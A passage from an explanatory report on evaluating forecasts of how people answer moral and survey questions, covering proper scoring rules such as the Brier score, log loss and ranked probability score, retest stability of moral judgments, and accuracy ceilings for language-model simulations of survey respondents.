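|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40% | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 45, 48, 51, 54% | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.235 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10% | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.390 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70% (true shares) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.190 |

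The forecaster who always answers 40% has perfect reliability, since 40% of all respondents approve, but no resolution. The compressed forecasts separate the four societies as well as the true shares do, but their poor reliability offsets nearly all the benefit. The reversed forecasts also have full resolution, because anyone who knew they were reversed could recover the true shares from them.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that the best way to correct a set of forecasts is to replace each one with the observed frequency in its group. Replacing 45% with 10%, 48% with 30% and so on would lower the compressed forecaster's score to 0.190. Finding these frequencies requires survey data from the same societies, so the correction is useful mainly if it can be learned on some questions and still work on new ones.

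### Proper scores

The Brier score belongs to a family of scores that a forecaster cannot expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs. Let S(q, i) be the penalty for forecast q when the respondent gives answer i. If the true shares are p, the expected penalty is Σ pᵢ S(q, i). The score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than p, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. Some works reverse the sign so that the forecaster maximises the score, as Gneiting and Raftery (2004) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

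The other common choice is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is −log qᵢ when the respondent gives answer i. Its expected value is:

Σ pᵢ (−log qᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how divided people are and doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the human answers from the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast matches the distribution of human answers exactly, so log loss is strictly proper and its lowest expected value is the entropy, which is 0.88 bits for a 70/30 split.

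The Brier score divides in the same way. If a share p of people approve and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The floor is p(1 − p), or 0.21 for a 70/30 split. These are the expected scores of several forecasts against that population:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.210 | 0.881 |
| 50/50 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
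| 88/12 | 0.242 | 1.047 |
| 100/0 | 0.300 | infinite |

A Brier score of 0.21 is the best achievable if people split 70/30 over an act, but very poor if 95% of them condemn it, because the floor is then just under 0.05. Some authors add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every figure, so the floor for a 70/30 split becomes 0.42.

The two scores rank the 50/50 and 88/12 forecasts in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Properness guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first, so the choice of score should depend on the purpose. Log loss suits a study of neglected minority views because, like Kullback-Leibler divergence, it has no upper limit.

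Researchers often set a minimum probability to keep log loss finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that a minimum of one in a thousand makes the score improper. If one person in 2,000 gives some answer, the forecaster scores better by stating zero than by stating the true share, because both get the same penalty and the freed probability can go to the common answer. The distortion affects only very rare answers. The Brier score needs no minimum because it is always finite.

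### Ordered answers

On a scale from "never" to "always justifiable", the Brier score and log loss ignore how far a forecast was from the answer given. The ranked probability score takes this into account by adding up Brier scores, one for each point where the scale can be cut in two:

RPS(q, y) = Σ (Gⱼ − Oⱼ)², for j from 1 to K − 1

Gⱼ is the forecast share of answers at j or lower, and Oⱼ is 1 if the respondent's answer y was j or lower and 0 otherwise. Forecasts A and B from the four-point question above have cumulative shares of (0.2, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). If the respondent answers "rarely", Oⱼ takes the values (0, 1, 1), so A scores 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.24 and B scores 0.56.

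Averaged over the whole population, A scores 0.68, C scores 0.73, and B and D score 0.76, while the true distribution scores 0.64. The order is the same as for Wasserstein distance, and the score is strictly proper. Weather forecasters often use the continuous version for quantities such as temperature. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from scoringrules, describes this version as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

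When forecasts are scored against single answers, much of the score comes from disagreement among people, so large differences in forecast quality can look small. For abortion in Greece in 2017, the true distribution would have an expected ranked probability score of 1.63. A forecast that gives every answer an equal share would score 1.74, only 7% worse, and a forecast that everyone answers 5 would score 2.41.

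Researchers therefore often report a skill score, the relative improvement over a simple reference forecast. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports skill scores for 14 "decision models", language models that return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. The models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and predicted their answers to 68 questions about work. The reference forecast used only the answer frequencies of 163 other employees, not the profiles.

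All 14 models did worse than the reference, by 6 to 55% on the ranked probability score and 7 to 62% on log loss. Yet they ranked employees about as well as a statistical regression trained on the real answers of the other 163. Their average rank correlation on a question was between 0.10 and 0.19, against 0.15 for the regression. The models' forecasts contained some information about who would answer higher or lower, but their averages were off. Using a model's average forecast for every employee scored 7 to 51% worse than the reference, about as bad as using the individual forecasts.

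The profiles helped little with prediction, since the regression improved on the reference by only 1%. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė blended each model's forecasts with the reference, the best weight on the model was 5 to 25%, and the blends scored within 1% of the reference. These questions were about work, and a person's religion or politics might be more useful for predicting their moral verdicts. The study still shows that a model can have a respectable rank correlation and forecast worse than a table of other people's answers.

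### Why distances mislead when few people answer

It might seem simpler to treat one person's answer as a distribution, with 100% on the answer given, and measure the distance from the forecast. Suppose 70% of a population approve of an act, and a researcher compares a forecast of q for "approve" with one randomly chosen respondent. If the respondent approves, the total variation distance is 1 − q. Otherwise it is q. The expected distance is:

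0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

The expected distance falls steadily as q rises. It is 0.42 for the true forecast, 70/30, and 0.30, the lowest possible, for a forecast of 100/0, so the forecaster scores best by claiming that everyone approves.

Exact-match accuracy has the same weakness. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans and checked how often each simulation gave the same answer as the real person. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time on 150 survey questions, and simulations based on demographic details were right 60.4% of the time. A forecaster could therefore score 59.3% while predicting no disagreement. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also asked the model for the probability of each answer and evaluated those probabilities with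 the Brier score.

Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder version of the problem. Writing h(x) for the entropy of a split between x and 1 − x, the expected divergence from one respondent is:

0.7 h((1 + q)/2) + 0.3 h(q/2) − ½ h(q)

The expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is lowest when q is about 0.82. It is 0.258 bits for a forecast of 82/18, against 0.266 for the true 70/30. Jensen-Shannon distance does worse, with an expected value of 0.50 for the true forecast and 0.30 for 100/0, which is again the best possible score.

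On an ordered scale, a forecast that puts everyone on the median answer has the lowest expected Wasserstein distance from a random respondent's answer. For abortion in Greece, the true distribution would be 3.3 steps from a random respondent's answer on average, while the forecast that everyone answers 5 would be 2.4 steps away.

A few more respondents reduce the problem but don't remove it. For a yes/no question, the expected total variation distance is lowest when the forecast equals the median of the shares that samples of that size would produce. With five respondents from the 70/30 population, the median is four out of five, so a forecast of 80/20 scores better than the true split. The problem is worst for minority views. If 5% of people approve of an act, a sample of ten will usually contain nobody who approves, so the best forecast is 0%. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017),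 in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove that for any sample size there is a divided population for which the best forecast is complete agreement.

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, give the general condition. They call a measure k-proper if, against samples of k observations, no forecast has a lower expected distance than the truth. Wasserstein distance fails, and in their simulations a forecast with too little spread beat the truth for every sample size up to 25. Measures derived from proper scores pass at every sample size. Squared error shows why. If x is the share who approve in a sample of n people, then:

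expected (q − x)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Sampling noise adds the second term, which is the same for every forecast and so cannot change which one comes first. With an absolute difference in place of the square, the noise does not separate in this way. It does with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sample from the forecast, and with the sum of squared differences between cumulative shares, which corresponds to the ranked probability score. Bellemare and colleagues recommend a version of this sum, the Cramér distance, in place of Wasserstein distance.

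This matters for the LeWiDi competition because Leonardelli and colleagues used Manhattan and Wasserstein distance with only four to six outside ratings of each response in the sarcasm data, four of each pair in the paraphrase data, and about five labels per item in the irony data. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, a team that predicted 80% could expect a better score against the labels of five annotators than a team that correctly predicted 70%.

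For yes/no labels, *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more intuitive than cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over the annotators. Squaring the Euclidean distance would keep much of that appeal, because an exact match would still score zero. The squared distance is also the Brier score's divergence, so predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected squared distance, however few annotators there are.

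The difference is negligible for a national survey. In Greece, 1,179 people gave a number for abortion. For that sample, the forecast of the share answering "never" that scores best by total variation would be within a tenth of a percentage point of the true share.

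## Repeated questioning: how often people change their own moral verdicts

The World Values Survey recruits new respondents for every wave, so it can't show how often individuals change their moral verdicts. That evidence has to come from studies that question the same people at least twice. Most of these studies used American or British participants. Participants rarely changed their answers on easy cases but often did on hard ones.

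The studies use two main statistics. Retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. A retest correlation is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If everyone's second answer were one point higher than their first, the correlation would be perfect but the agreement would be zero.

### Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of one. The best-known example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six such dilemmas to 288 people recruited online, nearly all British. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (the character definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same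 dilemmas again, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise.

The retest correlation averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. On average, 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points. In 14% of cases, the participant switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale six steps long. A psychologist who used a single dilemma to classify people as for or against such sacrifices would classify about one in seven differently a week later.

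Many of these changes cancel out across the population. About 6% of ratings moved onto the neutral midpoint and 5% moved off it, so the share of neutral answers hardly changed. A forecast of that share could be right in both weeks, even though many of the neutral answers came from different people in the second week.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations for the changes, but the data supported none of them. If participants had simply become more confident, ratings that changed without crossing the midpoint should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% did. Many participants changed their ratings on a few dilemmas each, so the changes did not come mostly from a few erratic people. Of all participants, 46% never crossed the midpoint.

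They also considered whether people had changed their minds for reasons, after further thought or discussion. A reasoned change should last, so they brought 241 of the participants back for a third session six to eight days after the second. Those who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing again. Scores for open-minded thinking, enjoyment of thinking and cognitive reflection poorly predicted who changed. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for just 17% of the changes between the first two sessions. This last test is the weakest of the three because people are not always good at explaining their own judgements.

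Another possibility is that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, because they are designed to set one moral concern against another. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared them with statements from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test passing influences such as mood or tiredness, which could have differed from one week to the next.

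### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices recurred in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order to disguise the repetition. The samples were small, with 19 people analysed in the first study and 52 in the second.

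Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. In the second study, stability was at least 99% for three cases designed to be easy and 86 to 88% for three designed to divide people. Only five of the 52 people in that study chose the same patient every time in all six cases. The first study's divisive cases were simpler, and stability on them ranged from 90 to 95%.

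When stability is 86%, retest agreement is lower than 86%. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ about a third of the time. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that two answers by the same person to one of the divisive cases in the second study would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each patient now had eight features. In the two easiest of the six recurring cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the features were evenly divided, two against two or four against four. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6 to 20% of answers, and did so more often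 in the evenly divided cases.

Someone who tossed a coin every time would have an expected rate of 34% on this measure over six presentations, the number that three sessions provide. The rate is below 50% because whichever patient they chose more often counts as their usual choice. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure guessing.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1. A pop-up window also let participants correct each choice, and they did so less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients was also a poor predictor of stability, since one case with five differences had a stability of 99%.

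Stability depended more on how close the decision was for the individual. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then calculated a total for each patient from those weights. On the divisive cases, stability correlated at 0.43 with the gap between the two patients' totals. Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less stable on choices that were close by their own standards.

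### Momentary noise or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues presented each recurring case twice per session, as Boerstler and colleagues had done in their second study. This makes it possible, in principle, to separate momentary noise from slower changes. Here are two invented people who answer the same case twice in each of five sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
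|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, A |
| Second person | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B |

Both people chose patient A eight times out of ten, so each has a stability of 80%. But the first person wavered within two of the sessions, while the second never did and seems to have changed their mind before the last one. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes, which leaves little time for anyone's values to change. The rate of disagreement within sessions therefore estimates momentary noise, and any higher rate between sessions suggests a slower change. Both studies pool all the presentations into a single stability figure, which would be the same for these two people.

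Separate rates would help, but they would not fully distinguish noise from slower change. Participants who recognised a case might repeat their earlier answer from memory, which would make the noise look too small. A bad mood that lasted all day would look like a slower change, even if the person returned to their old answer the next morning. The second person in the table might also return to their old answer in a sixth session.

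There is some indirect evidence of slower change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice. If the differences were only noise, agreement should not depend on the time between the sessions. Agreement did decline as the gap grew, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.12). The decline is also a poor guide to any one person, since some people changed far more than others. Among the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, the importance of the different features kept shifting from session to session.

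Models fitted to a person's choices can exaggerate how inconsistent that person is. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only a little more than the 73% for models of two different people. But when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89%. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices.

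### Scores built from many answers

Psychologists who study differences between people usually combine many answers into one score, which can be steadier than single answers. Luke and Gawronski found that such scores correlated at 0.81 and 0.84 over a month. They used the CNI model, which explains answers to dilemmas by sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, the score for consequences is the estimated probability that a person supports acting when the benefits exceed the costs and not acting when they don't. Estimating it requires answers to many dilemmas. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, reports 24 in the original set and 48 in a later version.

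Combining answers helps because momentary noise partly cancels. Suppose each of six ratings has a retest correlation of 0.66, ratings of different dilemmas correlate at 0.3, and the noise in each is independent. The retest correlation of a person's average rating would then be:

(0.66 + 5 × 0.3) / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.86

An average of several ratings is much steadier than the individual ratings, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier research than they look. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and Helzer and colleagues (2017) both reported a retest correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's was for single ratings, while Helzer and colleagues' was for each person's average over five yes/no answers.

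Even a score based on many questions can be unsteady. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire combines agreement with general moral statements into five scores, for concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations for these scores of 0.68 to 0.82 from one study and 0.46 to 0.75 from another. However steady the combined scores are, a forecaster who predicts answers to one question about abortion has to account for the noise in that one answer.

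### Survey questions, two years apart

Most people have heard arguments about abortion, but few have had to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley or which patient should get a kidney. In the General Social Survey, interviewers asked American adults about abortion, sex, suicide and euthanasia. Between 2006 and 2014, they interviewed three groups of people three times each. The interviews were two years apart, which is long enough for opinions to really change.

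Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used the first of these groups to separate noise from change. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in answers that does not come from noise:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If opinions never changed and answers differed only because of noise, all three correlations would be equal. If they were all 0.8, reliability would be 0.8. If there were no noise and opinions drifted steadily, a correlation of 0.8 over each two-year gap would give 0.64 over four years, and reliability would be 1.

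For questions about abortion and adult sexual behaviour, reliability ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. It was above 0.70 for questions about suicide and the end of life, but only 0.62 to 0.65 for those about teenage sex and laws on sexual matters. Reliability was much lower for beliefs about race, with a median of 0.49. These figures are not directly comparable with the retest correlation of 0.66 for the dilemmas, because the formula is meant to remove the effect of real change. For questions with few possible answers, Hout and Hastings also used a type of correlation that estimates agreement between underlying opinions. This usually gives a higher figure than correlating the recorded answers.

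In their later analysis of all three groups, *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, about 45% of the questions had a reliability above 0.70. The figure in the first report was 62%, but for a slightly different set of questions.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked how many changes in people's answers lasted. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered yes or no in all three interviews, 257 (11%) changed their answer between the first and the second. If each person had a fixed probability of saying yes, which could differ between people, half of those 257 should have kept their new answer in the third interview. Of the 257, 147 did, about 18 more than expected.

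Kiley and Vaisey take this excess as evidence that fewer than 1% of the sample changed their minds for good. That is probably a little low, because the half expected to keep the new answer anyway would include some people with a lasting change. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer, and the others who had switched had an even chance of keeping it, the observed number would imply about 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. On either estimate, most people who changed their answer had not changed their minds for good.

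The pattern was similar for most of the 183 questions and scales they examined. About 40% of these showed no evidence of lasting change, and by their method no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of people. Only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change on whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. The main exception among moral questions was gay rights, where all six items showed some lasting change, in years when prominent politicians were declaring support for gay marriage.

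People may also give steadier answers on issues they see as moral. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes that people said were based on morality were more stable, even after allowing for how certain people were and how important the issue was to them. The size of the effect varied by topic.

Taking a survey once can change how people answer it later. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that earlier participation changed the answers to at least some of the survey's questions. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains their main results, because people trying to appear consistent would not have changed their answers so often.

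### What is the forecaster trying to predict?

Researchers interpret unstable answers in at least three ways, and each implies a different target for a forecaster.

The first interpretation is measurement error, meaning that people have steady verdicts but sometimes misread the question or press the wrong button. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that such error may explain their results. Careless slips are a less plausible explanation for the kidney choices, since they should also affect easy cases, where people were about 99% consistent.

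If the changes are errors, the forecaster should predict people's steady verdicts, which the survey measures imperfectly. Suppose 5% of people approve of an act and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake. The survey will show 14% approval, so a forecaster who correctly predicts 5% will appear nine points off. Errors can even reverse a majority. If 55% of people favour patient A but pick A only 80% of the time, while the other 45% always pick B, A will receive 44% of the choices. For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues are wary of a case in which A won 53% of the choices but individual stability was only 86%.

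The second interpretation is that people really do change their minds. The forecaster should then predict verdicts at a stated date, and averaging a person's old and new answers would make the target less accurate. Views on gay rights in the United States fit this interpretation. The rise in the Greek average for abortion between 2017 and 2025 probably does too, because younger generations replacing older ones can't fully explain such a fast rise.

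Keswani and colleagues ask which verdict an AI system should follow when a person's preferences change. They think the answer depends on why the preferences changed, which choices alone cannot show. For example, many of their participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Someone who only wants to forecast the next survey needs to know whether a change will last until then, but doesn't need to decide whether it was legitimate.

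The third interpretation is that many people never had a firm verdict to report. Kiley and Vaisey trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that people often construct opinions during the interview. Boerstler and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a person who sees little difference between two patients chooses differently on different days without any change in their standards. This seems to best explain much of the instability in the kidney studies, because the instability was greatest where the choice was close and people took longer to decide. It is less convincing for abortion, because answers on that topic in the General Social Survey were fairly reliable.

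If a person has no firm verdict, the right forecast is a probability, such as a 70% chance of approving. The share of a population that will approve is still worth predicting, but it no longer shows how many people hold each view. Half of a sample might approve because half the population firmly does, or because everyone is undecided and equally likely to say yes or no. A single survey would look the same in both cases. If researchers questioned the same people again, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about half would in the second. Park and colleagues had the 1,052 Americans they simulated answer again after two weeks, so that they could compare how well the simulations and the people themselves reproduced the original answers.

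## Repeated questioning: what inconsistency implies for the best possible score

When people change their answers, forecasts of individual verdicts lose much more accuracy than forecasts of how a population will divide. Suppose 60 of 100 people usually approve of an act, and each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer when surveyed. About six of the 60 will say they disapprove, and about four of the other 40 will say they approve. A forecaster who knew everyone's usual verdict would mispredict about ten answers, but the share who say they approve would fall only from 60% to about 58%.

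If researchers repeated the survey, they could expect 58% again, because everyone would have the same chance of a slip as before. About 18 people would change their answers, but the changes in each direction would roughly cancel out.

### The same Americans, two weeks apart

The retest by Park and colleagues shows the same pattern in real answers. In 2024, the 1,052 Americans talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, mostly about their lives, and then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey. They answered the questions again about two weeks later. Park and colleagues dropped 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, leaving 150.

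In the November 2026 version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's first answers five times, each time using different information about the person: five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and ideology), a short self-description, the person's other survey answers, the interview transcript, or the transcript and the survey answers together. The information never included the person's answer to the question being predicted.

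The public General Social Survey, which asks a different sample of Americans, included 132 of the 150 questions in both 2022 and 2024. For these questions, the table compares each source with the participants' first answers. The public survey contains no information about the participants, so its score for individuals comes from predicting its most common answer for everyone.

| Source | Individual answers matched | Total variation distance |
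|---|---|---|
| Same people, two weeks later | 78.8% | 0.020 |
| Simulation: interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 0.106 |
| Simulation: interview | 68.2% | 0.125 |
| Simulation: survey answers | 68.0% | 0.144 |
| Simulation: demographic facts | 58.6% | 0.244 |
| Simulation: self-description | 57.8% | 0.271 |
| Public survey, 2022 | 56.3% | 0.071 |

People changed 21.2% of their answers, but on average only 2% of answers would have had to change for the two distributions to match. About nine tenths of the changes therefore cancelled out. Even the remaining 2% may not reflect any shift in opinion. If 21% of 1,052 people switched sides at random on a yes/no question, the result would change by about one percentage point.

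The best simulation got 28.2% of individual answers wrong, only a third more than the share people changed when asked again. However, its distributions were more than five times as far from the first survey's as the retest's were. People's inconsistency can reasonably explain many of a model's errors about individuals, but very little of its error about populations.

The public survey predicted individuals' answers least accurately but predicted distributions better than every simulation. Weighting it to match the participants' age, gender, race, education and party made little difference (0.075). To learn how Americans divide on a question already in the survey, it is therefore better to look up the result than to simulate it.

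### Accuracy as a share of retest agreement

People repeat only some of their answers when asked again, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match them all. Park and colleagues therefore planned to report normalised accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by the participants' retest agreement. A value of 1 means the simulation matches people's first answers as often as the people themselves do two weeks later.

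On all 150 questions, retest agreement was 79.5% and the best of the five simulations was right 72.8% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 92%. This sounds nearly perfect, but always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and so has a normalised accuracy of 75%. Random guessing, at 35%, would get 44%. A more informative measure is how far a forecast gets from the most common answer towards retest agreement:

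(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

| Forecast | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the way from the most common answer to retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |

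Park and colleagues average the ratios calculated for each person, so some of their normalised figures are a point higher. The demographic simulation has a normalised accuracy of 76% but does barely better than giving everyone the same answer. This is easier to see now that the study reports plain accuracy next to retest agreement in its main text.

Normalised accuracy is most misleading on questions where nearly everyone agrees. One item asks whether a police officer may strike a citizen who has used obscene language. An earlier set of simulations, which used GPT-4o and the interviews, matched 94% of the answers to this question, for a normalised accuracy of 1.0. They scored well because so few participants approved. The simulations could not predict which participants would approve, and the correlation between the simulated and real answers was −0.01.

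Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how common each answer is. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 30 questions about social and moral attitudes, the best simulation matched 69% of people's answers, and people matched 79% of their own when asked again. The simulation's normalised accuracy was therefore 87%, but its kappa was 0.40, only 65% of the human value of 0.62.

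A model can come close to the ceiling and still do worse than a simple baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored simulated questionnaires on how well they reproduced the statistical patterns in the survey of Lithuanian employees described earlier. The best of 37 language models scored 0.81, which is 91% of the 0.89 scored by the same 100 people's real answers. But a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that imitates the answer frequencies and correlations of other respondents, scored 0.82.

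Retest agreement is still useful for interpreting differences between groups. In the American study, the best simulation's accuracy varied by 5.2 points between political groups, and so did the participants' own retest agreement. Between income groups, accuracy varied by 2.6 points and retest agreement by 3.9. The simulation may therefore have done worse on some groups mainly because their answers were less consistent, rather than because of bias.

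### Why a forecaster can beat retest agreement

Retest agreement is often treated as a ceiling, but it is possible to do better. Suppose someone approves of an act with probability 0.8 each time they are asked. They will give the same answer twice with probability:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A forecaster who always guesses "approve" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118%. The score exceeds 100% because the person's second answer is noisy, while the forecaster always guesses the more likely answer. For a yes/no question, the accuracy of the best guess is never lower than retest agreement and can be up to 12.5 percentage points higher.

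How much better depends on who wavers. If some people toss a coin and everyone else is perfectly steady, the best possible accuracy equals retest agreement. If everyone is equally unsteady and retest agreement is A, the best possible accuracy is:

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

On the 52 yes/no questions in the American study, retest agreement was 88.4%, so the ceiling was between 88.4% and 93.8%, assuming people did not remember their first answers or change their minds. The best of the five simulations scored 83.8%, between 4.6 and 10 points below the ceiling. An open-weight model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions scored 86.1%.

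A forecaster can also have information that a retest lacks. The simulations with survey answers used answers from the same session as those they were predicting, so they could pick up a passing mood that affected several answers. When Park and colleagues scored the best simulation against the second set of answers, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The demographic simulation, which had no information that could reveal a mood, fell only from 60.4% to 60.3%. Real opinion changes could produce the same pattern, though few people are likely to change their minds on many questions within two weeks.

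On some questions, simulations matched participants' first answers more often than the participants did when asked again. When the question was whether their mother had worked while they were growing up, the GPT-4o simulations matched 97% of first answers, 1.05 times the participants' own rate. The interviewer had asked about this directly, so the simulations could find the answer in the transcript.

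Always guessing the most likely answer is the best way to match individuals but can hide all disagreement. If 100 people each approve with probability 0.8, guessing "approve" every time would match about 80 answers. Drawing each guess at random with the same probability would get the 80/20 split about right but match only about 68 answers.

This trade-off may explain some of the missing variety in simulated answers. On questions with ordered answers, the standard deviation of the best simulation's answers was 0.87 times that of the participants' answers. The ratio was 0.85 for a set of decision trees, a standard statistical method that chose each person's most likely answer based on their other answers. Choosing the most likely answer therefore seems enough to produce a shortfall of this size. The demographic simulation's ratio was 0.70, which is too low for this to be the full explanation.

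A forecaster who states probabilities avoids the conflict, because giving each of 100 people an 80% chance adds up to the correct 80–20 split. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared probabilities from simulations with a reference forecast that gave everyone the sample's own answer distribution. The simulation with both the interview and survey answers had a Brier score 28% better than the reference, compared with 21% better for the interview alone and 3% better for demographic facts.

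### The ceiling for a correlation

Many studies report a correlation instead of the share of answers matched, and noise limits that too. Psychologists usually derive the limit by writing each answer X as a steady verdict T plus momentary noise E that is unrelated to it. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from steady verdicts:

X = T + E

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the noise in two interviews is independent and equally large, the two sets of answers have only T in common, and the correlation between them is ρ. A perfect forecaster predicts T itself. The correlation of T with the recorded answers is:

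Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √ρ

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the retest correlation. It is higher than the retest correlation because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a forecast compares a noise-free prediction with one noisy answer. The single dilemma ratings described earlier had a retest correlation of 0.66, so a perfect forecaster of steady verdicts would reach a correlation of 0.81.

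A forecast can contain noise of its own, for example when a model gives different answers on different runs. The attenuation formula allows for both:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ of the human answers × ρ of the model's answers)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the retest correlation estimates what it would be without noise. On ordered questions, the best simulation's correlation with the participants' first answers was 0.64, and the retest correlation was 0.76. Both are the type of correlation that estimates agreement between underlying opinions. The ceiling is therefore √0.76, or 0.87, and the corrected correlation is 0.74. Using 0.76 as the ceiling would overstate the simulation's score, putting it at 84% of the maximum. On yes/no questions, the correction raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

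Brain researchers face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts recordings of brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers in the field often mistake reliability for the highest possible correlation. Reliability is the largest share of variance that a model can explain, so the highest possible correlation is the square root of reliability.

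#### Averages of many people

Forecasts of a population's average have a much higher ceiling, because noise shrinks when researchers average many answers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k answers, where ρ is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

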